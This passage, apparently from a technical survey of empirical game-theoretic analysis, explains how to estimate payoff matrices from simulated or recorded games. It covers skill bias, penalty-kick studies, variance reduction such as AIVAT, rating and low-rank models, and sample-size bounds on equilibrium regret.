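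Win rates can also depend on how players are matched. On Facebook, people who started a Blotto game won 51 per cent of the time against friends, 48 per cent against strangers they had picked from a list, and 38 per cent against random opponents whose identity they could not see. Kohli and colleagues suggest that players challenged people they expected to beat. The random opponents could also look up their challenger.

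### Remedies and their assumptions

The cleanest remedy is to assign strategies at random, so that strong and weak players are equally likely to use each one. In a simulation this takes no extra work. With people, the results carry over only if they play an assigned strategy as well as they would in the games the analyst cares about, and someone given an unfamiliar chess opening may not. Sometimes the assignment is already random. Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta (2008), in *Psychological Pressure in Competitive Environments*, studied football penalty shoot-outs in which a coin flip decided which team kicked first. Better teams were no more likely to go first, so a systematic difference in results could be attributed to the kicking order.

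If the games are already over, the analyst can stratify them by computing a separate win rate for each combination of skills. The analyst then averages the four rates in the table, using weights that don't depend on who chose which strategy. If half of all players are strong, each rate gets a weight of one quarter, and the average of 70, 50, 50 and 30 is the correct 50 per cent. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.3 points, because only 40 games in 1,000 pair a weak A player with a strong B player, but these games get a quarter of the weight.

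Stratifying works only if every combination contains some games and if, among players with the same recorded skill, the choice of strategy is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose the analyst correctly labels 80 per cent of strong players and 80 per cent of weak ones. After stratifying by these labels, A's estimated win rate is still 59 per cent, so stratifying removes only about three of the twelve points of bias.

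If the ratings are based on the same games, adjusting for them removes part of A's advantage when A is the better strategy, because winning with A raises its users' ratings. Ratings from earlier games with other strategies are safer to use.

Regression adjustment uses an equation in place of separate groups. A common choice works with the log-odds of winning, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A against B) + β × (skill of A's player − skill of B's player)

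The analyst estimates β from all the cells and takes the predicted win rate at equal skill as the payoff. In the example, with strong players scored 1 and weak players 0, β is 0.85 and the prediction is 50 per cent. Regression works better than stratification when data are sparse or skill is measured on a fine scale, but it requires a good measure of skill and assumes that the equation has the right form. If A is easy to use and helps weak players more than strong ones, a single β for every cell is wrong. A's payoff against B then depends on the players' skill, and the analyst must decide which players the matrix should describe.

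### Drift and selective reporting

A log may cover months or years, during which the rules, the players and their skill can all change. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time before a rule change and 40 per cent afterwards. If 80 per cent of their games came before the change, the pooled win rate is 56 per cent, even though A now loses more often than it wins. Other cells may have a different mix of old and new games, so the matrix as a whole may not match the game as it was at any point in the log. A shorter window reduces this risk but leaves fewer games in each cell. Ramos and Soria used three weeks of tournaments.

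Missing games can distort win rates even more. If A's players report every win but only half their losses, a true win probability of 50 per cent produces a recorded win rate of 67 per cent. Reporting some matchups less often than others does not cause this bias, as long as wins and losses in the same cell are equally likely to go missing. The analyst therefore needs to know how games get into the log, and the surest protection is a source that records every game.

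### Penalty kicks as a payoff matrix

Football penalties avoid several of these problems. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going, so kicker and keeper have to choose at the same time. Video shows both choices, so researchers can fill in all four cells of the matrix, which Walker and Wooders could not do for tennis.

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, used penalty kicks to test the same two predictions as Walker and Wooders, that success rates are equal and that the order of choices is random. He collected data on 1,417 kicks from 1995 to 2000, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. The data came from weekly television programmes that showed every penalty, and this complete coverage guards against selective reporting.

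Right-footed kickers tend to shoot to the keeper's right and left-footed kickers to the keeper's left, so Palacios-Huerta relabelled the directions as each kicker's natural and weaker sides. He counted the centre as part of the natural side, partly because players told him they found the two equally natural. This also avoided a nearly empty cell, because the kicker aimed for the centre and the keeper stayed there in only about 0.3 per cent of kicks, four or five in all. Overall, kickers chose the centre 7.5 per cent of the time and keepers 1.7 per cent. The resulting two-by-two matrix gives the share of kicks that scored.

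| | Keeper goes to weaker side | Keeper goes to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The formulas from the first section give an equilibrium in which the kicker chooses the weaker side 38.5 per cent of the time and the keeper goes there 42.0 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 40.0 and 42.3 per cent.

The predicted and observed frequencies match more closely than a sample of this size could guarantee. Both players chose the weaker side in only about 230 kicks, so the scoring rate for that combination has a 95 per cent margin of error of about six percentage points. If the true rate were six points higher, the predicted frequencies would be 42.8 and 46.7 per cent.

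Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 players with at least 30 penalties each. For three of them, success rates on the two sides differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, when about two would be expected by chance. As in the tennis data, tests on small samples can miss large differences. One kicker scored with 74 per cent of 19 kicks to one side and 90 per cent of 20 to the other, but the difference was not significant.

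The scoring rate also fell during matches, from 82.9 per cent in the first half to 73.3 per cent in the last ten minutes. That would distort the comparison if players changed their preferred side late in close games. When Palacios-Huerta left out late penalties in close games, two players failed the test instead of three.

The larger worry is that pooling players again mixes skill with choice. Suppose one kicker scores 90 per cent of the time on either side and shoots left in 80 per cent of kicks, while another scores 70 per cent on either side and shoots left in 20 per cent. Each behaves as equilibrium requires. Yet if they take equal numbers of kicks, the pooled scoring rate is 86 per cent on the left and 74 per cent on the right. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) faced this problem in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*. Most of their players took five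 penalties or fewer, too few for individual tests, so they looked for predictions that still hold when different players are pooled.

Testing each kicker separately accounts for differences between kickers but not between the keepers they face. Palacios-Huerta reran his tests on random subsets of each player's kicks and got similar results, which he took as evidence that each player was facing essentially one game. This check is weak because a random subset of a player's kicks will usually include much the same mix of opponents as the full set. A later field experiment, *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, recorded repeated kicks between the same pairs of players. Most players' behavior matched the theory's predictions when the analysis kept the pairs separate, but treating unequal opponents as alike produced false rejections of equilibrium play.

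### Inferring payoffs from how often players choose each strategy

All these estimates use wins or goals. Inverse game theory instead tries to infer payoffs from the players' choices alone. It assumes that their behaviour is an exact or approximate equilibrium and searches for the payoffs that would make it one. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how many observed choices are needed to estimate the whole set of payoff matrices consistent with the observed behaviour.

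Many payoff matrices fit the frequencies, even when the frequencies are known perfectly. In the two-by-two example, doubling each payoff's distance from 0.5 gives a first row of 0.70 and 0.30 and a second row of 0.40 and 0.60, but leaves the equilibrium mixtures unchanged. A matrix with 0.5 in every cell also fits, because all choices are then equally good and neither player can gain by switching.

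Rarely used strategies make the problem harder. In exact equilibrium, a strategy that a player uses even once in a million games must do as well as the player's other choices, while one the player never uses could do far worse. No practical sample is large enough to distinguish these cases, and Barbara and colleagues prove that the set of possible payoffs can be impossible to learn from exact equilibrium play. They recover guarantees by assuming that every strategy in use has some minimum probability, or by allowing the players to be slightly out of equilibrium.

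The assumption that players follow the equilibrium may fail. Azar and Bar-Eli's *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* describes conflicting experimental evidence on whether people play mixed equilibria. The Blotto data allow a direct comparison between actual and equilibrium play because the true payoffs are known. Three popular allocations beat one another in a cycle. 33-33-32-1-1 always beats 20-20-20-20-20, which always beats 35-35-10-10-10, which beats 33-33-32-1-1 with probability 0.9. In a game limited to these three, the equilibrium plays 20-20-20-20-20 about 29 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. Among Facebook players who chose one of the three, 60 per cent chose 20-20-20-20-20, 25 per cent chose 33-33-32-1-1 and 15 per cent chose 35-35-10-10-10.

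These players had many other allocations to choose from, so they had no reason to play the equilibrium of the smaller game. An analyst who assumed that they did would get the payoffs badly wrong. The frequencies would imply that the advantage of 35-35-10-10-10 over 33-33-32-1-1, measured from an even contest, is four times that of 33-33-32-1-1 over 20-20-20-20-20. Under the rules, the first advantage is 0.4 and the second is 0.5.

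## Reducing the error without running more simulations

Halving the standard error of a win rate takes four times as many games. When running that many is impractical, analysts have two other options. They can remove some of the luck from the results, which keeps each estimate centred on the true payoff, or they can fit a model that uses the results in some cells to improve the estimates in others. A model can reduce the variance much further and can estimate payoffs for cells with no results, but it introduces a bias that more games will not remove.

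### Replaying the same luck

Whether a player gains by switching strategies depends on the difference between two cells. If the analyst uses the same list of random seeds in both, the two strategies face the same shuffles and dice rolls, and luck that helps one will often help the other. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. If one game's score has variance s² in each cell, and scores from the same seed have correlation r, the difference between two such scores has variance:

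2s²(1 − r)

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance compared with separate seeds, for which r is zero. In row 2 of the two-by-two example, this reduces the number of games needed to detect the ten-point difference between the columns with 80 per cent power from about 390 per cell to about 195.

Every game in a cell still has its own seed, so each win rate remains unbiased and keeps its usual standard error. But the errors in different cells are no longer independent, so the analyst must compute the standard error of a difference from the paired scores.

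The equilibrium mixtures in the example depend only on differences between cells, so they become more precise too. The value of the game becomes less precise, because it is roughly an average of the four cells and their errors cancel less when they share seeds. If sharing seeds gives every pair of cells a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the computed value rises from about 0.28 to 0.64 times the variance of one cell. Separate seeds are better for an analyst who mainly wants the value.

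Shared seeds also do little to reduce the error if the two games soon stop using the same random numbers for the same events. If one strategy triggers an extra dice roll, every later random number may serve a different purpose in the two games. Giving each source of chance, such as the shuffle or the dice, its own stream of random numbers reduces this problem.

A related method plays each deal twice, with strategies A and B swapping seats so that each plays both hands. This works when the payoff is an average over both seats, as it is when a coin toss decides who moves first. Suppose the better cards win 60 per cent of deals whoever holds them, and two equally skilled strategies win the other deals at random. In those 60 per cent, each strategy wins once, so the cards have no effect on the total. Playing every deal twice then makes 1,000 games as informative as 2,500 independent ones.

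### Adjusting for measured luck

Sometimes the analyst can't replay the luck but can measure it. A control variate is a quantity, such as the strength of the opening hand, that varies with the score and has a known average. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, set out the standard correction:

adjusted score = v − c(w − ω)

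Here v is the score, w is the control variate and ω is its known average. The adjustment averages zero for any fixed c, so it adds no bias. The best c is the covariance of v and w divided by the variance of w. If the correlation between v and w is r, this choice reduces the variance to 1 − r² times its original value.

Suppose that in row 1, column 1 of the example, the row side is equally likely to start in a good or a bad position. It wins 90 per cent of games from the good position and 30 per cent from the bad one, so its true win probability is 0.60. The analyst's 100 games produced 57 wins, but only 44 games began from the good position. The best c is 0.6, so the adjusted estimate is 0.57 − 0.6 × (0.44 − 0.50), or 0.606. Since r² is 0.375, the adjusted estimate from 100 games is as precise as an unadjusted estimate from 160.

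A weaker influence is hardly worth measuring. If the two positions led to wins 70 and 50 per cent of the time, r² would be only 0.04. The analyst usually has to estimate c. Estimating it from the same games as the win rate can add a small bias, which disappears as the number of games grows.

*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, applies this approach to a game from the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest between automated traders. Six programs buy components, assemble computers and sell them over 220 simulated days. Profits depend heavily on customer demand, which drifts at random during the game. The researchers' own program placed a huge order on the first day to block its rivals' early orders, and they wanted to know whether this tactic raised profits for everyone.

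Estelle and colleagues fitted a straight line relating average profit to average demand, once for games with the blocking order and once for games without it. They then simulated the demand process alone 200,000 times to find its distribution, and averaged each line over that distribution. Simulating that many complete games would have taken almost 23 years. Before the adjustment, programs made an average of $3.97 million with the blocking order and lost $4.02 million without it. After the adjustment, they made $5.20 million with it and lost $1.41 million without it, so differences in demand accounted for about a sixth of the apparent benefit. Estelle and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a straight line introduces some bias, but they judge that the lower variance makes up for it in small samples.

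Each run of this game takes seven processor-hours, and Wellman and colleagues report that adjusting for demand reduced the simulation needed by up to 50 per cent. Later results are consistent with that figure. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) measured demand separately for cheap, mid-range and expensive computers, and found that demand explained 35 per cent of the variance in average scores in the 2005 tournament and 46 per cent in 2006. The paper applied one set of coefficients to all the programs in a tournament, so an error in the assumed average demand would shift every payoff equally and leave the equilibria unchanged.

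### Adjusting for every card and decision in poker

A poker hand contains many chance events, and a single measure of luck accounts for little of their combined effect. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that even this result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

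The action-informed value assessment tool corrects the score separately for each chance event, using a rough estimate of how good each situation is for the player. Suppose a player's estimated chance of winning is 0.8 after a good card and 0.4 after a bad one, and the cards are equally likely. The average before the deal is 0.6, so the method subtracts 0.2 from the final score after the good card and adds 0.2 after the bad one. These corrections average zero even if the estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 are wrong, because the probabilities of the cards are known. Poor estimates therefore make the method less effective but don't bias the result.

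An earlier method, MIVAT, made such corrections for cards. AIVAT also makes them for the decisions of any player whose strategy is known, because those decisions can be random too, as when a program bluffs 30 per cent of the time. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held. The opponent cannot see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so one observed hand gives information about many possible ones.

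Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. They used only one side's strategy in the analysis. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

| Method | Standard deviation (chips per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
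| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT plus averaging over unseen alternatives | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The reduction was almost the same against a much stronger program. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, near-perfect estimates of each situation and knowledge of both strategies reduced the standard deviation by almost 99.9 per cent. When one side called or raised at random, the estimates fitted the play less well and the reduction was between 48 and 75 per cent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method was even more effective with the poker program DeepStack.

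The guarantee against bias holds only if the analyst chooses the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this condition with 10,000 hands between human professionals and the program Pluribus, tuning the estimates to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. This is impossible, since one player's gain is another's loss, and even a tenth of a big blind per hand is an immense win rate. By tuning for statistical significance instead, they could get a significant result showing that any player had won, or that the same player had lost. They also propose giving less weight to hands whose corrections are uncertain, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43 per cent but can introduce bias.

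AIVAT is well suited to simulated games because the analyst has the code for both strategies. The main extra work is programming, since the analyst must be able to compute the probability of every action a strategy might have taken.

### Pooling chance events across cells

All these corrections require the probabilities of the chance events. If these are unknown, the analyst can estimate them using data from every cell in which the same event occurs. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) does this by recording the game as a tree of moves and chance events instead of keeping only the final payoffs.

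In their worked example, player 1 moves, a chance event has outcome A or B, and player 2 sees the outcome and responds. Ten runs of one pair of strategies give an average payoff of 95.9. The six runs with outcome A average 97.5, and the four with outcome B average 93.5. In ten runs of another pair, player 1 makes the same move and A occurs five times. The chance of A depends only on player 1's move, so the researchers pool the 20 runs and estimate that chance as 11/20, or 0.55. The estimated payoff for the first pair becomes 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7. They also pool the payoffs of runs that follow the same path through the tree.

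The estimate is unbiased if the tree is correct. If the chance of A also depends on something the tree leaves out, pooling mixes different probabilities.

In the example with good and bad starting positions, knowing the probability of a good position removed 37.5 per cent of the variance. Estimating that probability from ten equally sampled cells instead of one would remove about 34 per cent. The remaining variance comes from games that start in the same position and end differently, and pooling the starting positions can't reduce it.

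Konicki and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest payoff error that shrinks by a factor of √c when c combinations of strategies share the start of a path. Their tree-based method had lower average error than plain averaging in all three artificial games they tested. In the largest game, the error from plain averaging grew as they added strategies without adding simulations, while the error from their method quickly levelled off. Payoffs in these games varied little once the chance events had happened, so pooling would probably help less in a game whose result is still uncertain after the events in the tree.

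### Ratings as a payoff model

None of these methods can estimate a cell that has no games. To do that, the analyst has to assume something about how the cells are related. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each strategy has a single strength, θ, and that only the difference in strength matters:

probability that i beats j = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Chess Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale. They replace e with 10 and divide the rating difference by 400, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of games.

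Ten strategies playing one another have 45 separate win probabilities, but if each probability depends only on the difference in strength between the two strategies, a model needs to estimate only nine differences. Every game then helps to estimate every cell. For example, A's and B's results against C help to estimate how often A beats B. When the strategies are close in strength and every pair plays equally often, the fitted win probability has only 2/n of the variance of the raw win rate, where n is the number of strategies. With ten strategies, 100 games in each cell are therefore as good as 500, but only if the model is right.

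The model cannot represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of strengths can put strategy A above B, B above C and C above A. If each beats the next with probability 0.60, the best fit gives all three the same strength and enters 0.50 in every cell, however many games the analyst runs. Every strategy then looks like an equilibrium choice, although an opponent can win 60 per cent of games against any player who always chooses the same one.

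Ratings also determine the form of the equilibrium before the analyst collects any data. A strategy's fitted win probability against any opponent rises with its own rating, so the highest-rated strategy is always a best response. It is always a pure equilibrium for both sides to play that strategy, and this is the only equilibrium unless strategies tie for the highest rating. A rating model can help an analyst find the strongest strategy, but it can't show whether players need to mix.

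Giving rows and columns separate ratings doesn't solve the problem. In the two-by-two example, row 1 is better against column 1 and row 2 is better against column 2, which a single rating for each row can't represent. Fitted to the true win probabilities, the model rates the rows equally and estimates the row player's chance of winning as 0.525 against column 1 and 0.475 against column 2, whichever row is played. Always playing column 2 therefore appears to be best for the column player, but a row player who noticed this could win 55 per cent of games by always playing row 2.

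### Models that allow cycles

One extension, multidimensional Elo, gives each strategy two more numbers, u and v, and adds a term to the log-odds:

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

The numbers u and v place each strategy at a point on a plane. If three equally strong strategies lie at equal distances around a circle, the added term favours each one over the next, which reproduces rock-paper-scissors exactly. More pairs of numbers allow more complicated cycles. Adding u and v removes much of the saving in a small table, since the model must now estimate 30 numbers for ten strategies, in place of 45 win probabilities. With 100 strategies, it estimates 300 numbers in place of 4,950 probabilities.

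How much a rating model needs terms for cycles depends on the strategies being compared. Wellman and colleagues describe a "spinning top" pattern, in which cycles matter less as strategies get closer to equilibrium play. Czarnecki and others found this pattern in many popular two-player games. Plain ratings may therefore predict results better among strong strategies than among mediocre ones.

Low-rank matrix completion is a more general approach. A matrix has rank 1 if each entry is the product of a number assigned to its row and a number assigned to its column. It has rank r if it is the sum of r rank-1 matrices but no fewer. If the rank is low, a few entries determine the rest. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) show in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* that the number of entries needed to evaluate n strategies well grows in proportion to nr log n, whether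 or not the observed payoffs are noisy. For 100 strategies and rank 2, nr log n is about 900, compared with 10,000 entries in the whole matrix, but the theory does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

The analyst also has to choose which matrix to assume has low rank. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) considers the win probabilities, their odds and their log-odds. In tests on a table of simulated football strategies, completing the log-odds generally gave more accurate rankings than completing the odds. Assuming low rank does not rule out cycles, because a log-odds matrix of rank 2 can represent either a set of ratings or a simple rock-paper-scissors cycle.

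Assuming too low a rank can make the estimated equilibrium badly wrong, as the two-by-two example shows. Suppose the analyst knows every cell except row 2, column 2, and assumes that the odds have rank 1, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. The known odds are 1.5 and 0.667 in row 1, and 0.818 in row 2. The missing odds must then be 0.667 × 0.818/1.5 = 0.364, which gives a win probability of 27 per cent, whereas the true figure is 55 per cent. Row 1 therefore appears better against both columns, but a row side that always played it would win only 40 per cent of games against column 2.

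Matrix completion works best when the missing entries are random. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) considers players who know only the payoffs of actions they have tried. In its model, every entry is equally likely to be observed, and recovery relies on payoffs being spread out rather than concentrated in a few entries. When players choose their own strategies, entries are not equally likely to be observed, because the missing ones belong mostly to unpopular strategies.

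An overestimate in an empty cell is especially harmful when the analyst is searching for good strategies, because it draws the search towards that cell. Wellman and colleagues mention a deliberately conservative completion method by Shao and others (2025), which favours equilibria with relatively good support in the data. Nguyen and Wellman (2026) also take a conservative approach to fixed datasets in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and find equilibria with lower regret than those found by earlier methods of this kind.

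### Learning payoffs from similar strategies

If the strategies can be described by numbers, the analyst can predict a missing payoff from the results of similar strategies. In the three-bidder auction from the first section, bidding 0.3 against two rivals who bid 0.3 earns 51.5, and bidding 0.5 against them earns 44.2. Wellman and colleagues use the halfway point, 47.85, as the interpolated payoff for bidding 0.4. The simulated payoff is 50.48.

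Straight-line interpolation puts the loss from switching to 0.4 at 3.65, when it is only 1.02. Because an average of two payoffs can't exceed the larger one, this method can never show a profitable strategy between the tested points, much as ratings can never show a cycle. A curve through the payoffs for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 is more accurate. It predicts 48.85, but this closes less than half of the gap between the straight-line estimate of 47.85 and the simulated result.

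More flexible models are useful mainly in games with many players, where a full payoff table is too large to estimate. A game with 100 interchangeable players and five strategies has about 4.6 million distinct strategy combinations. *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) trains a neural network to predict what each pure strategy would earn if everyone else played a given mixture. The analyst needs only these payoffs to compute the mixture's regret.

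The training starts with mixtures spread across the whole range. The researchers draw a strategy for every player from each mixture, run the simulator and record the payoffs. A single run gives a poor estimate of the mixture's average payoffs, but the network combines results from many similar mixtures. The researchers then use its predictions to find a candidate equilibrium, simulate mixtures close to it, retrain the network and solve the game again. In their experiments, they used half of the runs for the initial spread and half for ten rounds of this refinement. Predictions far from equilibrium can remain poor without affecting the answer.

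Sokota and colleagues compared their neural network method with an earlier one based on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for fitting smooth functions. The two performed similarly in congestion games, where a choice becomes less attractive as more players make it, but the neural network found much better approximate equilibria in games with more complicated payoffs. All the test games came from formulas, which let the researchers measure the true regret but may have made the payoffs smoother than those of a real simulator. The method depends on having many interchangeable players, so it offers little to an analyst with a small two-player table.

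### Testing a model on held-out cells

Methods that remove luck help most when each run takes a lot of computing and chance strongly affects the result. Models that predict win rates help most when there are many strategies and few games in each cell. Suppose a model's predictions are typically off by three percentage points. For closely matched strategies, a raw win rate from 100 games is typically off by five, so the model is more accurate until each cell has about 280 games.

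To find out how large a model's errors are, the analyst can leave some cells out, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the observed win rates. The differences include sampling error in the win rates as well as the model's own error:

average squared difference = (model error)² + p(1 − p)/N

If the typical difference is seven points and each held-out cell has 100 games, the model's error is √(49 − 25), or 4.9 points, so it predicts a cell about as well as 100 games do. This calculation requires holding out whole cells along with their mirror images. The held-out cells must also use different seeds from the others, or shared luck will make the model look too accurate. Wellman and colleagues note that Jordan and Wellman used similar tests in 2009 to choose between models, for example to decide whether two strategies were alike enough to merge.

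A rating model may predict most of a large table well and still miss the one cycle that determines the equilibrium, so besides the average score, the analyst should check the cells that the equilibrium strategies and their best replies depend on. If the empty cells involve unusual strategies, accuracy on cells held out at random is a poor guide to accuracy on the empty ones. Simulating a few of the empty cells is a better test.

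The analyst can combine the model's prediction with the observed win rate by using the prediction as the prior mean for a cell, with a weight that reflects the model's measured accuracy. If the model's typical error is five percentage points, its prediction should count for about 100 games. Suppose it predicts 55 per cent for a cell where the row side has won 15 games out of 20. The combined estimate is then (100 × 0.55 + 15)/120, or 58 per cent. If the row side had won 750 games out of 1,000, the estimate would be 73 per cent.

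## How payoff errors limit the quality of the equilibrium

The equilibrium calculation treats the estimated payoffs as exact, but even careful estimates contain some error. When the equilibrium is mixed, the calculated strategies are therefore almost never an exact equilibrium of the true game. However, their regret, which is the most either side could gain by switching strategies, is at most twice the largest payoff error in the table.

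### The two-epsilon bound

Let ε be the uniform error, the largest absolute error over all cells. Tuyls and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of the empirical game has regret of at most 2ε in the true game. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of cells, so if every cell is within ε of the truth, that average is too. At an equilibrium of the empirical game, neither side can gain by switching strategies under the estimated payoffs. The estimated payoffs before and after a switch are each off by at most ε, so a switch can gain at most 2ε in the true game.

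- The new row's true payoff is at most its estimated payoff plus ε.
- Its estimated payoff is at most that of the equilibrium mixture, since no switch brings a gain in the empirical game.
- The mixture's estimated payoff is at most its true payoff plus ε.

Together, these imply that the new row's true payoff is at most 2ε above the mixture's. The same argument applies to the column player and to every player in a larger game. If the solver returns only an approximate equilibrium, with regret α in the empirical game, the bound becomes 2ε + α.

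Suppose the analyst runs each cell of the two-by-two example 100 times and gets the following numbers of wins for the row side.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 66 (expected 60) | 38 (expected 40) |
| **Row 2** | 43 (expected 45) | 58 (expected 55) |

In the equilibrium of this table, the row side plays row 1 with probability 0.349 instead of 0.333, and the column side plays column 1 with probability 0.465 instead of 0.50. The largest payoff error is 0.06, in row 1, column 1, so the regret is at most twice that, 0.12. With these mixtures the row side actually wins 49.98 per cent of games. It could win 50.35 per cent by always playing row 2, and the column side could hold it to 49.77 per cent by always playing column 2. The true regret is the larger of these two gains, about 0.004, which is far below the bound.

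The regret reaches 2ε only if the estimates overstate the payoff of the equilibrium mixture by the full ε and understate the payoff of the best alternative by the full ε. Some samples come close to this, so no factor smaller than 2 holds for every table.

The value of the game can be estimated more accurately than the regret bound suggests. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) showed in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* that the error in the value is at most ε. The worst-case payoff of each row mixture differs by at most ε between the true and estimated games, so the highest worst-case payoff also differs by at most ε. Here the computed value is 0.510 and the true value is 0.50.

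### Where the true equilibria lie

The two-epsilon bound applies to the equilibria the analyst finds. It leaves open whether the true game has others that the analyst has missed. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, answered this with a pair of containments:

true equilibria ⊆ 2ε-equilibria of the empirical game ⊆ 4ε-equilibria of the true game

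For any fixed pair of strategies, a player's current payoff differs by at most ε between the true and empirical games, and so does the best payoff the player could get by switching. Regret is the difference between these two payoffs, so it differs by at most 2ε. A true equilibrium has no regret in the true game, so it has at most 2ε in the empirical game. Any pair of strategies with regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game has at most 4ε in the true game.

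An analyst who lists every 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game will therefore include every true equilibrium. Listing only the exact equilibria of the empirical game could miss some of them. In the table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins, the true equilibrium has a regret of 0.01 because the row side appears to gain by always playing row 1. The true equilibrium is therefore not an exact equilibrium of that table, but its regret is well below the limit of 0.12.

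The list can be very long, however. If the column side keeps to its computed mixture, the row side can play row 1 with any probability from 0 to 0.95 and the pair will still be a 0.12-equilibrium of the table. The containments limit how much the players can gain by switching, but they may barely narrow down which mixture is correct.

### Making every cell accurate at once

The analyst does not know the true errors, so to use these results they need a value of ε that is probably at least as large as the error in every cell. Separate 95 per cent intervals are not enough, because in a table of 100 cells about five of them will miss the true payoff. If the cells are independent, the chance that none will miss is only 0.6 per cent.

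The analyst also cannot decide in advance to check only the cells the equilibrium uses, because the equilibrium depends on the simulated data. It tends to give more weight to strategies that, by chance, won more often in the simulations than their true win rates would predict. A guarantee for the computed equilibrium therefore has to hold for every cell it might have used.

The usual solution combines Hoeffding's bound with the Bonferroni correction. After N games, one cell's error reaches ε with a chance of at most 2exp(−2Nε²), so the chance that at least one of k cells fails is at most the sum, 2k exp(−2Nε²). Setting this to a failure probability d and solving for N gives:

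N = ln(2k/d)/(2ε²)

For a ten-by-ten table with ε = 0.05 and d = 0.05, the formula gives ln(4,000)/0.005, or about 1,660 games per cell and 166,000 in all. The regret of the computed equilibrium is then at most 0.10, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

The number of games required depends mainly on ε. A regret guarantee of 0.05 would take about 664,000 games, and one of 0.01 would take 16.6 million. The number of games per cell depends much less on the number of cells. At the original ε and d, a single cell would need 738 games, and each cell of a 100-by-100 table would need 2,580. Reducing d from 5 to 1 per cent adds only 19 per cent to the number of games.

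Here k is the number of estimated payoffs, which may be smaller than the number of entries in the table. Cousins and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game one side's payoffs determine the other's, so k includes only one side's. Symmetry reduces k further, since a symmetric game with ten strategies and no draws has only 45 payoffs to estimate. Each payoff then needs 1,500 games, which lowers the total to 67,500.

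Tuyls and colleagues use a slightly different correction, which multiplies the cells' chances of success instead of adding their chances of failure. It requires the cells to be independent, and in the ten-by-ten example it saves only five games per cell. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prefer the sum because payoffs in a simulator may depend on shared conditions such as the weather. The sum does not require independence, so it also remains valid when the analyst reuses random seeds across cells.

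Real data sets are often too small for a useful guarantee. When Tuyls and colleagues compared three versions of AlphaGo, one version was a pure equilibrium of the empirical game. With as few as 63 games in a cell, and taking ε = 0.15, they could be only 78 per cent confident that its regret was at most 0.30. A strategy wins half its games against itself, so even if that bound holds, another version could still beat the supposed equilibrium strategy 80 per cent of the time.

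If payoffs can vary over a range c, the formula for N gains a factor of c², so a wider range requires more samples. Tuyls and colleagues also analysed a three-by-three table for Leduc hold'em in which results ran from −13 to 13, so c² was 676. They had 100 samples for each cell, but would have needed 886,000 per cell to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

### What variance-sensitive bounds save

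Hoeffding's bound assumes that payoffs vary as much as their range allows. Bennett's inequality uses the variance as well. For a largest variance of v across the cells, Cousins and colleagues give a sufficient number of games per cell:

N = 2 ln(2k/d) × [c/(3ε) + v/ε²]

Hoeffding's formula is the same except that it drops the c/(3ε) term and replaces v with its largest possible value, c²/4. Bennett's bound therefore requires fewer games when the variance is well below that maximum, and slightly more when the variance is close to it.

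For win rates, the matchup with a win probability nearest to 50 per cent determines v. The table below shows the games needed per cell for 100 cells, with ε = 0.05 and d = 0.05.

| Win probability in the closest matchup | Hoeffding | Bennett |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,659 | 1,770 |
| 70% | 1,659 | 1,504 |
| 90% | 1,659 | 708 |
| 95% | 1,659 | 426 |

With this ε, Bennett's formula is better only if every win probability is below 37 or above 63 per cent. Few tables of serious competitors will meet that condition. The analyst can still save games by giving each cell only the number its variance requires. If 20 of the 100 cells have win probabilities of 50 per cent and the other 80 have win probabilities of 95 per cent, the total falls from 166,000 games to about 69,500.

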